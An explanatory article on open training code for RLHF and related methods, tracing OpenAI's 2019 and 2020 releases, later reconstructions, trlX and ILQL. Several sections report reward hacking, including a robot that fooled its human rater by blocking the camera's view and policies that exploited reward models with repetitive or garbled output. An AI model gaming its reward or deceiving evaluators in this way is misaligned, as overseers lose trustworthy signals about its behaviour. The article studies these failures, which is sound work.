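# Open code for training language models on preferences, from early RLHF to reinforcement learning for reasoning

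## What does preference-training code contain, and which parts matter for safety?

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). At that stage, the model may well follow a question with more questions, because web pages often do. Everything developers do to the model afterwards is called post-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces estimates by SemiAnalysis that post-training grew from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

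Some post-training methods use preferences. Someone compares two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like it. The best-known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a neural network learns from many such choices to score answers, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the approach on video games and simulated robots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a language model, GPT-2, and OpenAI's InstructGPT made it the standard recipe in 2022. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developers of the most complex models have not published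 full details of their training. Anyone outside those companies who wants to study the process therefore depends on open code.

### One turn of the training loop

The code draws a batch of prompts from a dataset. The model in training, which the field calls the policy, writes an answer to each; an answer sampled in this way is a rollout. Something scores the answers. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's internal weights so that high-scoring answers become likelier and low-scoring ones less likely, and the next batch goes to the slightly changed policy. A run repeats this for thousands of batches or more. In symbols, the change to the weights $\theta$ is

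$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability the policy gives to that answer. The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to make the answer likelier. $A$, the advantage, is a number for how much better the answer did than expected, and when it is negative the weights move the other way.

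In classic RLHF the score comes from a reward model, because people cannot read that many answers. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human choices to learn from, while their policy wrote two million answers in a run. A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer the programmers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They fit it to comparison data, the records of which answer people preferred, on the assumption that the chance of someone preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

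$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 73%. If it scores 3 points higher, the chance is 95%. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change these predictions, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another score.

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The code runs each answer through both models and compares the probabilities they assign. The further the policy has moved from its starting point, the more the code subtracts from the reward. This deduction is called the KL penalty, after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the measure of distance, and a setting called beta controls its strength.

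The value model, or critic, predicts the reward the policy can expect at each point in an answer. The advantage measures the actual reward against this prediction, so a score of 5 counts as good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 3 and bad on one where it usually gets 6. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in the early RLHF codebases, relies on a value model and also clips each update to limit how far a single batch can move the policy. The critic adds a lot of computation because it is typically another large language model that has to be trained alongside the policy. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also notes that the critic's estimates become unreliable on long chains of reasoning.

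So a PPO codebase loads four networks, and much of the later work on open code has gone into removing them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on comparison data, without a reward model, critic or sampling. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the critic by comparing the scores of several answers to the same prompt.

### Why safety researchers wanted this code

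Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and before preference training a programmer usually wrote it by hand as a formula. OpenAI's safety team argued in *Learning from human preferences* (2017) that using a simple formula in place of a complicated goal can lead to "undesirable and even dangerous behavior". To demonstrate an alternative, the team trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to define. The robot learned from about 900 human choices between pairs of short clips, which took a person less than an hour. The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, and it produced a less elegant flip.

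Christiano and colleagues stated the aim more generally, as training systems on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. They tied this to the worry that a system's objective might differ from its makers' values. Their partners at DeepMind gave a further reason in *Learning through human feedback*. A person who keeps comparing clips during training can notice and correct bad behaviour, which they describe as a crucial part of any safety system.

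Language came next because most of what people care about is hard to express in a simulated robot. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues hoped that training on language would let criteria such as "don't lie" enter the reward. They also wanted to lay the groundwork for schemes like debate, in which models argue in front of a human judge. They said they expected the method to make models more capable too. It did, which is the main reason the code has so many users who have no interest in safety.

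Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not want. In an early example, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the person who watched the clips and supplied the reward into thinking it had grasped the object. OpenAI fixed that case by drawing lines in the scene to help people judge depth.

### The parts that matter for safety

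The learned reward model is the first part to examine, since it holds whatever the training run has captured of people's judgment. Researchers can give it answers and see which ones it scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how a policy can drift away from its starting model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses without really improving. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering fresh human comparisons throughout training prevented this in their experiments.

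What the reward model learns depends in turn on the comparison data, and on the instructions and labelling tools used to collect it. Ziegler and colleagues hired labellers through the company Scale AI and asked them to choose the best of four texts. Any two of the researchers agreed on the best text about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The hired labellers agreed with each other, and with the researchers, between 38% and 46% of the time. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. They seem to have favoured copied sentences because these are quick to verify, and the model learned to copy. The labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones in 96% of cases, while the researchers thought the human-written ones were better. Explaining this result requires the comparisons and the instruction sheet as well as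 the finished model.

The KL penalty limits how much damage a flawed reward model can do. Ziegler and colleagues used it partly to keep the policy generating text for which the reward model's scores were still valid. Without the penalty, a model they trained to write cheerful prose produced strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". The penalty also measures how far training has moved the model. Lambert reports that many versions of RLHF code adapted for reasoning now turn off the penalty.

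A separate harm constraint gives harm its own score and limit, so that an answer's helpfulness cannot offset its danger. OpenAI's 2019 project had no such constraint. Its harm rule was a line in the labellers' instructions for the cheerful-text task, telling them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative. The rule affected the model only by lowering a single score that also covered everything else.

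That arrangement went wrong during the project in a way that shows why people need to check a run while it is going. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English while it was trained toward the lowest possible scores. Sexually explicit text scored lowest, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. They suggested something like Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any labeller stop the training. Training code can provide similar safeguards by showing a person samples from the policy at intervals, running evaluations during training, and issuing warnings when a measurement looks wrong. Hugging Face, which maintains the training library TRL, was still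 planning automatic warnings of this sort when it published *TRL v1.0* (2026). One example is a warning that fires when all the answers to a prompt get nearly the same score, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from.

The last part is documentation of the details that make the code work. RLHF programs are full of small decisions. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, rescaled the reward model's scores to an average of 0 and gave a flat −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. The developer vwxyzjn set out to document choices like these in *lm-human-preference-details*, a small reimplementation meant to reproduce the learning curves of OpenAI's 2019 code. When a model games its reward, such notes can help safety researchers tell whether the training method or a bug caused it.

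### What it means for a part to survive

Suppose a university group published a training library in 2021 with a script that pauses the run every 500 steps, shows a person twenty random answers, and continues only if that person approves. Five years later, the script still runs when a student installs the library with the 2021 versions of everything it needs, but nobody has replied to a bug report since 2022, so nobody maintains it. A larger framework has copied the script, and its developers repair it with every release, but it is off by default and few users switch it on. A third framework has no such script but saves every answer to a log that a researcher can read. The log keeps part of the script's function, but it can't stop a run.

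Open codebases differ in whether they still run and whether they are maintained. Anyone can download OpenAI's *lm-human-preferences*, the repository for the 2019 paper, but a notice there gives its status as "Archive" and warns that the code may no longer work because the company moved the files it depends on to another storage provider. TRL is maintained. It went from version 1.0 on 31 March 2026 to version 1.14 by 10 September, when *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) described a new feature of that release. But maintenance differs within the library. The list of training methods in Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation labels PPO as experimental, but not DPO, GRPO or reward modelling.

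Defaults matter because most people start from an example and change as little as possible. The introductory GRPO example in Hugging Face's TRL library uses a reward function that checks whether the answer is correct. A user who copies it trains without a learned reward model, although TRL includes a tool for training one, with an example further down the same page. Unsloth, Axolotl and other projects build directly on TRL, so a change to its defaults also reaches their users.

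Survival in another form is the hardest of the four to judge. Hugging Face describes reward models as having looked essential under PPO, become optional under DPO and then returned as verifiers, programs that check a final answer or run tests on code. That describes the software fairly, since the training loop again receives a score. But it is a much weaker kind of survival for the purpose OpenAI and DeepMind had in 2017, because a program that checks arithmetic does not contain anyone's judgment about a task that only people can assess.

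### Codebases from 2019 to 2026

The release and commit dates for OpenRLHF, verl, PipelineRL, PRIME-RL and Tinker come from Hugging Face's comparison of nine libraries, published on 31 March 2026.

| First public | Codebase | Maker | Main method | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | lm-human-preferences | OpenAI | PPO with a learned reward model | Archived; last change July 2023 |
| 2020 | TRL | Leandro von Werra and colleagues, now Hugging Face | PPO at first; now also DPO, GRPO and others | Version 1.14 by September 2026 |
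| 2020 | summarize-from-feedback | OpenAI | PPO with a learned reward model | Not in the 2026 comparison |
| 2022 | trlX | CarperAI | PPO | Not in the 2026 comparison |
| 2023 | DPO reference code | Stanford researchers | DPO | Not in the 2026 comparison |
| 2023 | Safe RLHF | Peking University | PPO with a separate harm constraint | Not in the 2026 comparison |
| 2023 | OpenRLHF | OpenRLHF team | PPO, GRPO and relatives | New release in late March 2026 |
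| 2024 | verl | ByteDance | PPO, GRPO and relatives | New release in late March 2026 |
| 2025 | PipelineRL | ServiceNow | GRPO | No formal release; last commit March 2026 |
| 2025 | PRIME-RL | Prime Intellect | GRPO-style | Last release February 2026; commits in late March |
| 2025 | Tinker | Thinking Machines Lab | Hosted service; users write the method | No formal release; commits in late March 2026 |

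## What did OpenAI release in 2019 and 2020, and does it still run?

OpenAI published code for learning from human choices three times between 2017 and 2020, but none of the releases lets a user repeat the whole process on a language model. The first, RL-Teacher, followed the 2017 work on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* presented it in August 2017. It had a network that learns which actions a person would approve of, an example agent to train on that network's predictions, and a web app for collecting people's feedback. Apart from the agent, it came to under 1,000 lines of Python. The 2019 release trains a language model but has no tool for collecting people's choices. The 2020 release includes the choices and the finished models but, going by its documentation, no program for training new ones.

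### How the 2019 code learns a reward

Ziegler and colleagues started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and trained it on two kinds of tasks. In the style tasks, it continued a short book passage with 24 tokens that had to be either happy or vividly descriptive. In the summary tasks, it condensed Reddit posts or news articles.

Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four answers to each prompt, because reading a prompt takes time and this gave more than one comparison per reading. They had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but labellers' ratings drifted as the model changed, and a careless worker who gave everything a 7 or an 8 could pass the quality checks.

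Training the reward model on the labellers' choices reduces this loss:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_0$ to $y_3$ are the four answers and $b$ is the number of the answer the labeller picked. (The equation in the paper lacks the minus sign, and minimising it as printed would train the model to score the labellers' choices lowest.) The fraction is the probability that the reward model gives to the labeller's choice. If all four answers score equally, the probability is 25% and the loss is 1.39. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than each of the others, the probability rises to 71% and the loss falls to 0.34. With two answers, the fraction becomes the formula for paired comparisons given earlier.

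The team also tried to make the reward model and the policy share one network, hoping that a reward model trained alongside the policy would stay strong enough to resist exploitation. This failed because the policy was trained on so many more examples than the reward model that the shared network could not perform both tasks well.

### The penalty and the controller that adjusts it

PPO then trains the policy on a modified reward:

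$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

The policy is $\pi$ and the reference model is $\rho$. Suppose training has made an answer 400 times more likely. The natural logarithm of this ratio is about 6. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a close study of the released code, gives 0.15 as the starting value of beta for the style tasks, so this answer loses 0.9 points. That is a large penalty because the code scales the scores to a standard deviation of 1. The KL divergence is the average of the log ratio over the policy's own answers. The researchers measured it in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

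In the style tasks the penalty had a job beyond keeping the reward model's scores valid. The labellers judged only style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They also gave the formula for the best policy that this reward allows:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

At a beta of 0.15, if one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other is about 790 times what it was in the reference model. So the penalty allows very large changes when the reward model's scores clearly differ, but it prevents the policy from settling on text that the reference model would almost never produce, unless the score is enormous. DPO later built on the same relation between score and probability.

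A fixed beta gave uneven results. Two runs that differed only in their random seed could end up at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the team therefore chose a target distance and let the code adjust beta after every batch:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

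If the measured KL is 9 nats and the target is 6, the KL is 50% too high and the raw error is 0.5. The code clips that to 0.2, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds 1, which gives 1.02. It then multiplies beta by 1.02, so a beta of 0.15 becomes 0.153. If the KL stayed that high, beta would double in 35 batches.

The controller also weakens the penalty when the KL is below the target. If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 4, the code multiplies beta by 0.98 and keeps lowering it until the KL reaches 6. The target is therefore a distance the policy is meant to reach, and an upper limit on drift would need different code. The team set the target at 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for happy text. For summaries, they kept beta fixed at 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news.

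### What the labels bought

The style tasks needed few labels. After training on 5,000 human choices, labellers preferred the model's text to the untuned model's 86% of the time for descriptiveness and 88% for happiness. Using 20,000 choices made no clear difference. For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues trained another model on scores from a classifier that had learned to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time, which supports asking people rather than relying on an automated substitute.

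Training the summarization models took 60,000 choices by labellers. The resulting models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. They also learned where to copy from. Reddit summaries opened with the post's first three words in 28% of all cases, but in only 0.2% of cases where the post began with "hi", "so" or something similar. Copying also kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model, and found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 6 and 6 for the untuned model. A model trained first on human-written summaries and then on the labellers' choices copied far less, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate.

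The labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's summaries for 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles. The reward model seems to have learned the labellers' habits quite well. Better training code would not have fixed the problem, which was the habits themselves.

The team blamed the labelling system for part of this. In the summary tasks, people judged the policy's latest output while it trained, and the code retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. OpenAI said labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes, which left little time to check them. By the time anyone identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's choices. But collecting labels during training did help. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to those of a model trained only on choices between the original model's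 outputs for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles.

### What OpenAI left out in 2019

The public code covers only the offline case, in which people finish labelling before the policy starts to train. OpenAI stated in the documentation that the repository has no code for generating labels, and that it had tested the programs only on the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The company also released trained versions of that model and some of the human labels. Those labels came from the experiments with the larger model, so a user who trains the public version with them trains it on people's choices between texts that another model generated.

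The missing online system matters for the sign error described earlier. Reversing the whole of $R$ would have turned the penalty into a reward for distance from the reference model. The second reversal put the penalty right again and left only the score backwards, so in effect PPO was maximising

$$-\,r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence would therefore probably have looked normal, but anyone who read a few samples would have seen the problem immediately.

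The team's online system already paused when labels fell behind schedule, so the stop button that the researchers wanted for labellers might have been a modest addition. The public version has no place for such a button, because labelling ends before the policy generates any text.

### The 2020 release

A year later, much of the same team returned to Reddit summaries, mainly to fix the labelling. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the stream of urgent requests with large batches, and after each batch the models were retrained on everything collected so far. The researchers trained the labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring how often each labeller agreed with the researchers. Labellers now compared two summaries and rated their confidence on a nine-point scale. Before they saw the original post, they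 wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss.

It worked. On one set of comparisons the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. (Guessing would give 50%, so these figures are not directly comparable with the four-way ones from 2019.)

The training also changed. The policy now started from a model already trained on human-written summaries, which also served as the reference. Stiennon and colleagues fixed beta at 0.05 for their main runs, dropped the controller, and shifted the reward scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. The 2019 code had kept the value model as an extra output on the policy, but updates to a shared network could damage the policy early in training. They therefore gave the value model its own network, starting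 from a copy of the reward model. The four-network arrangement of later PPO code comes from this change.

People preferred summaries from the new 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 65% after correcting for its longer summaries.

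They also tested how much a policy can be optimized against a reward model before the scores stop matching human judgment. Using an earlier reward model, they trained policies with different values of beta, one of which ended up 250 nats from its starting point, and asked people to judge the results. The summaries improved with light training but got worse with more, and eventually the reward model tended to prefer the summaries that people liked less. This experiment measured reward hacking directly, which required both an adjustable penalty and people to check the scores. The researchers also found that when a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 63% of the time.

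OpenAI opened the repository, *summarize-from-feedback*, in September 2020. Its documentation, as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, describes the contents as code to run the models. One script writes summaries and another scores them with the reward model. According to the paper, the release covers only the 1.3-billion-parameter models and includes a model card (a short document on a model's uses and limits). Most outsiders could not have trained the models anyway, because reinforcement learning on the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 320 days.

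The data is the more valuable part of the release. It contains 64,832 comparisons, each recording which model wrote each summary and an anonymous code for the labeller. Many also include the labeller's notes and confidence. Researchers can use these records to check whether a strange preference in the reward model comes from one labeller, one batch or the labellers as a whole.

### Running the 2019 code

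The writer Gwern Branwen was one of the first people outside OpenAI to use the 2019 code, from November 2019 to January 2020. His *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an attempt to train GPT-2 to write better folk tunes in ABC, a text notation for music. OpenAI had used eight data-centre graphics cards, but Branwen had two consumer ones, so he cut the PPO batch from 512 answers to 18 to make the program fit. The release had no labelling tool, so he wrote a script that played two tunes for about ten seconds each and recorded the preferred one.

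Then every tune scored −1, because the code gave that score to any sample without a full stop, and ABC notation rarely uses them. Branwen had read about this rule in the paper without realizing how it would affect music, and eventually removed it by hand.

After about 7,400 ratings, the trained model won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons against the ordinary one. The policy had kept producing tunes that the reward model wrongly scored highly, often just a few notes repeated over and over, and Branwen had to keep a long list of these patterns for the script to reject automatically. He had also weakened the penalty, lowering beta from 0.15 to 0.02, and raised the KL target from 6 nats to 25, because the original settings seemed to stop the model from exploring. These changes may have made the exploitation worse, though Branwen mainly suspected that there were too few ratings.

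OpenAI seems never to have planned to maintain the code. Another developer's copy, last changed more than six years ago, already carries OpenAI's archive notice, so the company must have added the notice fairly soon after publication. The MIT licence lets anyone reuse and repair the code, and OpenAI's repository has 16 open issues.

Some of the data has since disappeared. In *About bookCorpus and tldr/train-subset.json*, shuyuthriving asked on Hugging Face's website for copies of the book passages and the Reddit training subset because the originals were no longer available. Hugging Face had the same problem in 2023, when Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra tried to run the original program and found part of the data lost or corrupted. They substituted similar datasets.

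The only type of machine they found that could run the program with its original settings had eight Nvidia V100 cards with 32 GB of memory each. A single V100 ran out of memory because the code cannot process a large batch in smaller pieces. Eight V100s with 16 GB each also ran out. The newer A100 cards had enough memory but could not run TensorFlow 1.x, the old version of Google's machine-learning library that the code depends on. Amazon was the only cloud company offering the right machine, at about $31 an hour. One summary run took almost four days and cost nearly $3,000.

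### Details that the paper leaves out

Huang (who publishes code as vwxyzjn), Liu and von Werra rewrote the program in PyTorch, the library that most researchers now use, and adjusted it until its learning curves closely matched the original's on the style tasks. Several of the details they recovered from the original affect how much the policy changes during training.

The code shows exactly how OpenAI scaled the reward model's scores. Before and after training the reward model, the program has the untuned language model write a set of answers, scores them, and measures the average and standard deviation of the scores. It then sets a multiplier and an offset that bring the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. If someone skipped this step and the raw scores had a standard deviation of 5, a beta of 0.15 would restrain the model only a fifth as much as intended.

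Another is that the code applies the penalty at every token but adds the reward model's score only at the last. In an example from Hugging Face, an answer has three tokens and a score of 0.4. After one update, the policy's log-probabilities differ from the reference model's by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64. With a beta of 0.15, the rewards for the three tokens are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.30. The last is the score minus a penalty of 0.10. The first two are slightly positive because the policy is now less likely than the reference model to write those tokens. The published example omits the minus sign in front of beta, so copying it would turn the penalty into a bonus.

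TensorFlow and PyTorch implement the Adam optimiser differently. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradients plus a small constant, which prevents division by a number near zero. TensorFlow adds the constant at full size from the start. PyTorch adds it at a different point in the calculation, so its effective value starts much smaller and grows. The same setting therefore produces larger early updates in PyTorch. Over the first two training epochs, PPO clipped the policy's changes 4.4 times as often in PyTorch, and an approximate measure of KL divergence was six times as large. The smallest GPT-2 still trained well enough, but the largest drifted as far as 17.5 nats from its reference model in one run. Even a line-by-line translation of OpenAI's code into PyTorch could produce a policy that drifts faster.

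The team could not reproduce the summaries. The reward rose, but the model overfitted, and they struggled to get the copying behaviour that Ziegler and colleagues had reported. That behaviour is the best-known failure in the 2019 paper, and no one has yet independently reproduced it from the paper's code.

### Rebuilding the 2020 results

Huang led a second reconstruction, this time of the 2020 work. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) trained open Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using OpenAI's comparisons, which were still intact, and repeating every run with four random seeds. OpenAI's finished 1.3-billion-parameter model was also still usable, and the two larger Pythia models outperformed it, as judged by GPT-3.5 rather than by people. GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model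 to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, but it may favor longer summaries, which those models tend to write.

Using the labellers' records, Huang and colleagues found that their smallest reward model predicted people's choices correctly 77% of the time in one batch but 51% in another, about the same as chance. OpenAI had not documented the batches in enough detail for them to explain the difference.

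Without OpenAI's training script, which would have settled the details, they also had to guess at parts of the procedure. For example, they supposed that OpenAI had gone through the same 116,722 posts more than eight times to reach a million training episodes. That guess was probably wrong, because the appendix to the 2020 paper describes a larger pool for this stage, 287,790 posts before the team held back about 5%. The guess evidently did little harm to the results.

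Two of the four runs with the smallest model failed. Their policies ended up about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model. At a beta of 0.05, a distance of 85 nats subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, but the reward model's scores had risen by more than that. These runs beat the others on the measure that PPO maximises, yet GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. When the researchers read the summaries, they found words run together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The team published the model files and training logs, including those from the failed runs, so other researchers can study this example of reward hacking without paying for training.

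Both reconstructions involved TRL authors. Two of them, von Werra and Huang, wrote the 2023 study with Liu, and a third, Lewis Tunstall, advised the 2024 project. Hugging Face presented the 2023 rewrite as a teaching tool and referred readers who wanted to train larger models to TRL.

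## How did trlX open this training to outsiders, and what became of it?

CarperAI released trlX in October 2022 so that outsiders could run RLHF on models far larger than the small GPT-2 that OpenAI had used to test its public code. CarperAI was a new lab that started inside EleutherAI, a collective that trains open language models. Humanloop, one of CarperAI's partners, called the lab a subsidiary of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. In an announcement a week after the release, CarperAI described trlX as the first public implementation of RLHF that could train models with billions of parameters. It also promised to release a large instruction-following model, with Scale AI and Humanloop helping to collect the human feedback.

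A programmer gives trlX a model and a reward function, which can be any Python code that turns answers into numbers. The first example in CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the library's front page, rewards an answer each time "cats" appears in it. So in 2022 a user could already run the whole training loop with no human judgment in the reward. For training a reward model, CarperAI pointed users to a separate library called autocrit.

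### Fitting larger models into memory

PPO needs several large networks in memory at once. trlX reduced memory use with a design called Hydra, which freezes a model's lower layers. Because these layers don't change, the policy and the reference model can share one copy of them and need separate copies only of the top layers. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, tested Hydra on models with up to 20 billion parameters, using the simple task of writing text with positive sentiment. Each model could reach its highest reward with about half its layers frozen, and freezing saved nearly 50% of the memory for the larger models. They also used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights unchanged and train small matrices added to them. At 6.9 billion parameters, this meant training 0.03% as many weights and using a third of the memory.

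Freezing layers also kept the policy closer to the reference model, in some cases close enough for the researchers to remove the KL penalty. But the remaining layers may still change the answers a great deal, so researchers who drop the penalty still need to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

Larger models have to be spread over many graphics processors (GPUs), and trlX supported several ways of doing it:

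- Data parallelism gives every GPU a copy of the model and a different part of the batch.
- Sharding divides the stored weights among the GPUs.
- Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a few consecutive layers.
- Sequence parallelism splits up the tokens of a text.

CarperAI took most of this from existing software. It used Hugging Face's Accelerate and Microsoft's DeepSpeed for models of up to 20 billion parameters, and Nvidia's NeMo for larger ones. Havrilla and colleagues reported training models of up to 70 billion parameters, about 90 times the size of the one in OpenAI's 2019 experiments. According to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, version 0.5.0 added NeMo support for ILQL, trlX's other training method, and version 0.7.0, the last release, added it for PPO.

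### How ILQL learns from finished answers

PPO keeps generating new answers, which can take up to ten times as long as the forward and backward passes that update the model. Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) avoids this by learning from a fixed set of answers that already have rewards. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues at Berkeley introduced it in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022), a few months before trlX appeared.

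The method first trains an ordinary language model to imitate all the answers in the dataset, good and bad. A second network then learns two numbers at every token. $Q(h,a)$ estimates the total reward to come if the text so far is $h$ and the next token is $a$. $V(h)$ estimates what the text so far is worth if it continues well. Training reduces

$$\big(R + \gamma V(h') - Q(h,a)\big)^2 + \big|\tau - \mathbb{1}[u<0]\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = \hat{Q}(h,a) - V(h)$$

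where $R$ is any reward received at this token, $h'$ is the text with the new token added, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\hat{Q}$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the network. The first term pulls $Q$ towards the value of wherever the token leads. The second makes $V$ optimistic. If $\tau$ is 0.9, an estimate that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount.

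Snell and colleagues use film reviews to explain why this matters. Suppose the goal is praise, and reviews that begin "The movie was" are all worth 7 points. Half of those that begin "The movie wasn't" are complaints worth 0, and the other half are the warmest reviews, worth 10. A method that averages gives "wasn't" a value of 5 and therefore prefers "was". With $\tau$ at 0.9, ILQL gives "wasn't" a value of 9 and prefers it, because the good continuation can still be chosen afterwards.

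The network might also overrate tokens that the dataset never contains, so a further loss term lowers their $Q$ values relative to those of the tokens that do appear. When the finished system writes, it takes the imitation model's probabilities $\pi_{\text{data}}$ and adjusts them:

$$\pi(a\mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid h)\, e^{k\,(Q(h,a)-V(h))}$$

If $k$ is 1 and a token is worth 2 points more than $V$, its weight is multiplied by 7.4. This weighting has the same form as Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the imitation model as the reference. A user can therefore adjust how closely the output follows the imitation model by changing $k$, without training again.

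Snell and colleagues tried ILQL on four million Reddit comments, using a toxicity filter that scored harmless comments 0, moderately toxic ones −5 and toxic ones −10. ILQL's replies averaged 0, while a model trained to imitate only the harmless comments averaged −0.74. A version of ILQL trained to win upvotes averaged −5 on the same filter, so upvotes evidently don't discourage toxicity. All these experiments used the smallest GPT-2, and training took about twice as long as ordinary imitation.

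### What the trlX experiments found

Havrilla and colleagues repeated OpenAI's Reddit summarization work with models from 440 million to 20 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on human-written summaries, trained a reward model on OpenAI's comparisons, and ran PPO. For ILQL, they skipped the reward model and instead gave each preferred summary a reward of +1 and each rejected one −1.

Human annotators preferred the PPO summaries to those of the same-sized fine-tuned model more than 70% of the time at the two largest sizes. ILQL did slightly worse with a fraction of the compute. Havrilla and colleagues describe their win rates as comparable to the original ones, but the OpenAI figure they plot beside theirs measures wins over human-written summaries, so the two aren't directly comparable. ROUGE scores, which count the words a summary shares with a human-written one, fell slightly after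 PPO, as they had in OpenAI's work. A tutorial on the same replication, Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, points out that ROUGE measures resemblance to one person's summary, which readers may not prefer.

The other main experiment used Anthropic's conversations between people and an assistant, in which people had marked the better of two replies. PPO and ILQL both beat the fine-tuned models at least 60% of the time. PPO began to exploit the reward model when training ran too long or the KL penalty was too weak, so the team used large batches and stopped early. ILQL seemed much less prone to this, which makes sense, since with +1 and −1 labels it has no reward model to exploit. The labels also worked better than scores from the reward model, which sometimes scored the worse reply higher.

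Supervised fine-tuning turned out to cause most of the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability that OpenAI had reported with InstructGPT. The 20-billion-parameter model answered 25.9% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. After fine-tuning on the preferred replies it answered 4.1%, and adding PPO left it at 3.7%. When the team applied PPO without fine-tuning first, the model answered 22.7%, and with ILQL it answered 25.1%. PPO without fine-tuning worked only for the larger models.

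The reward did not account for harm. The team trained on only the helpful part of Anthropic's data and told annotators that if a user asked for something harmful, they should not count the harm against a reply. Annotators rated harmfulness separately, so the experiment could measure harm but did nothing to limit it.

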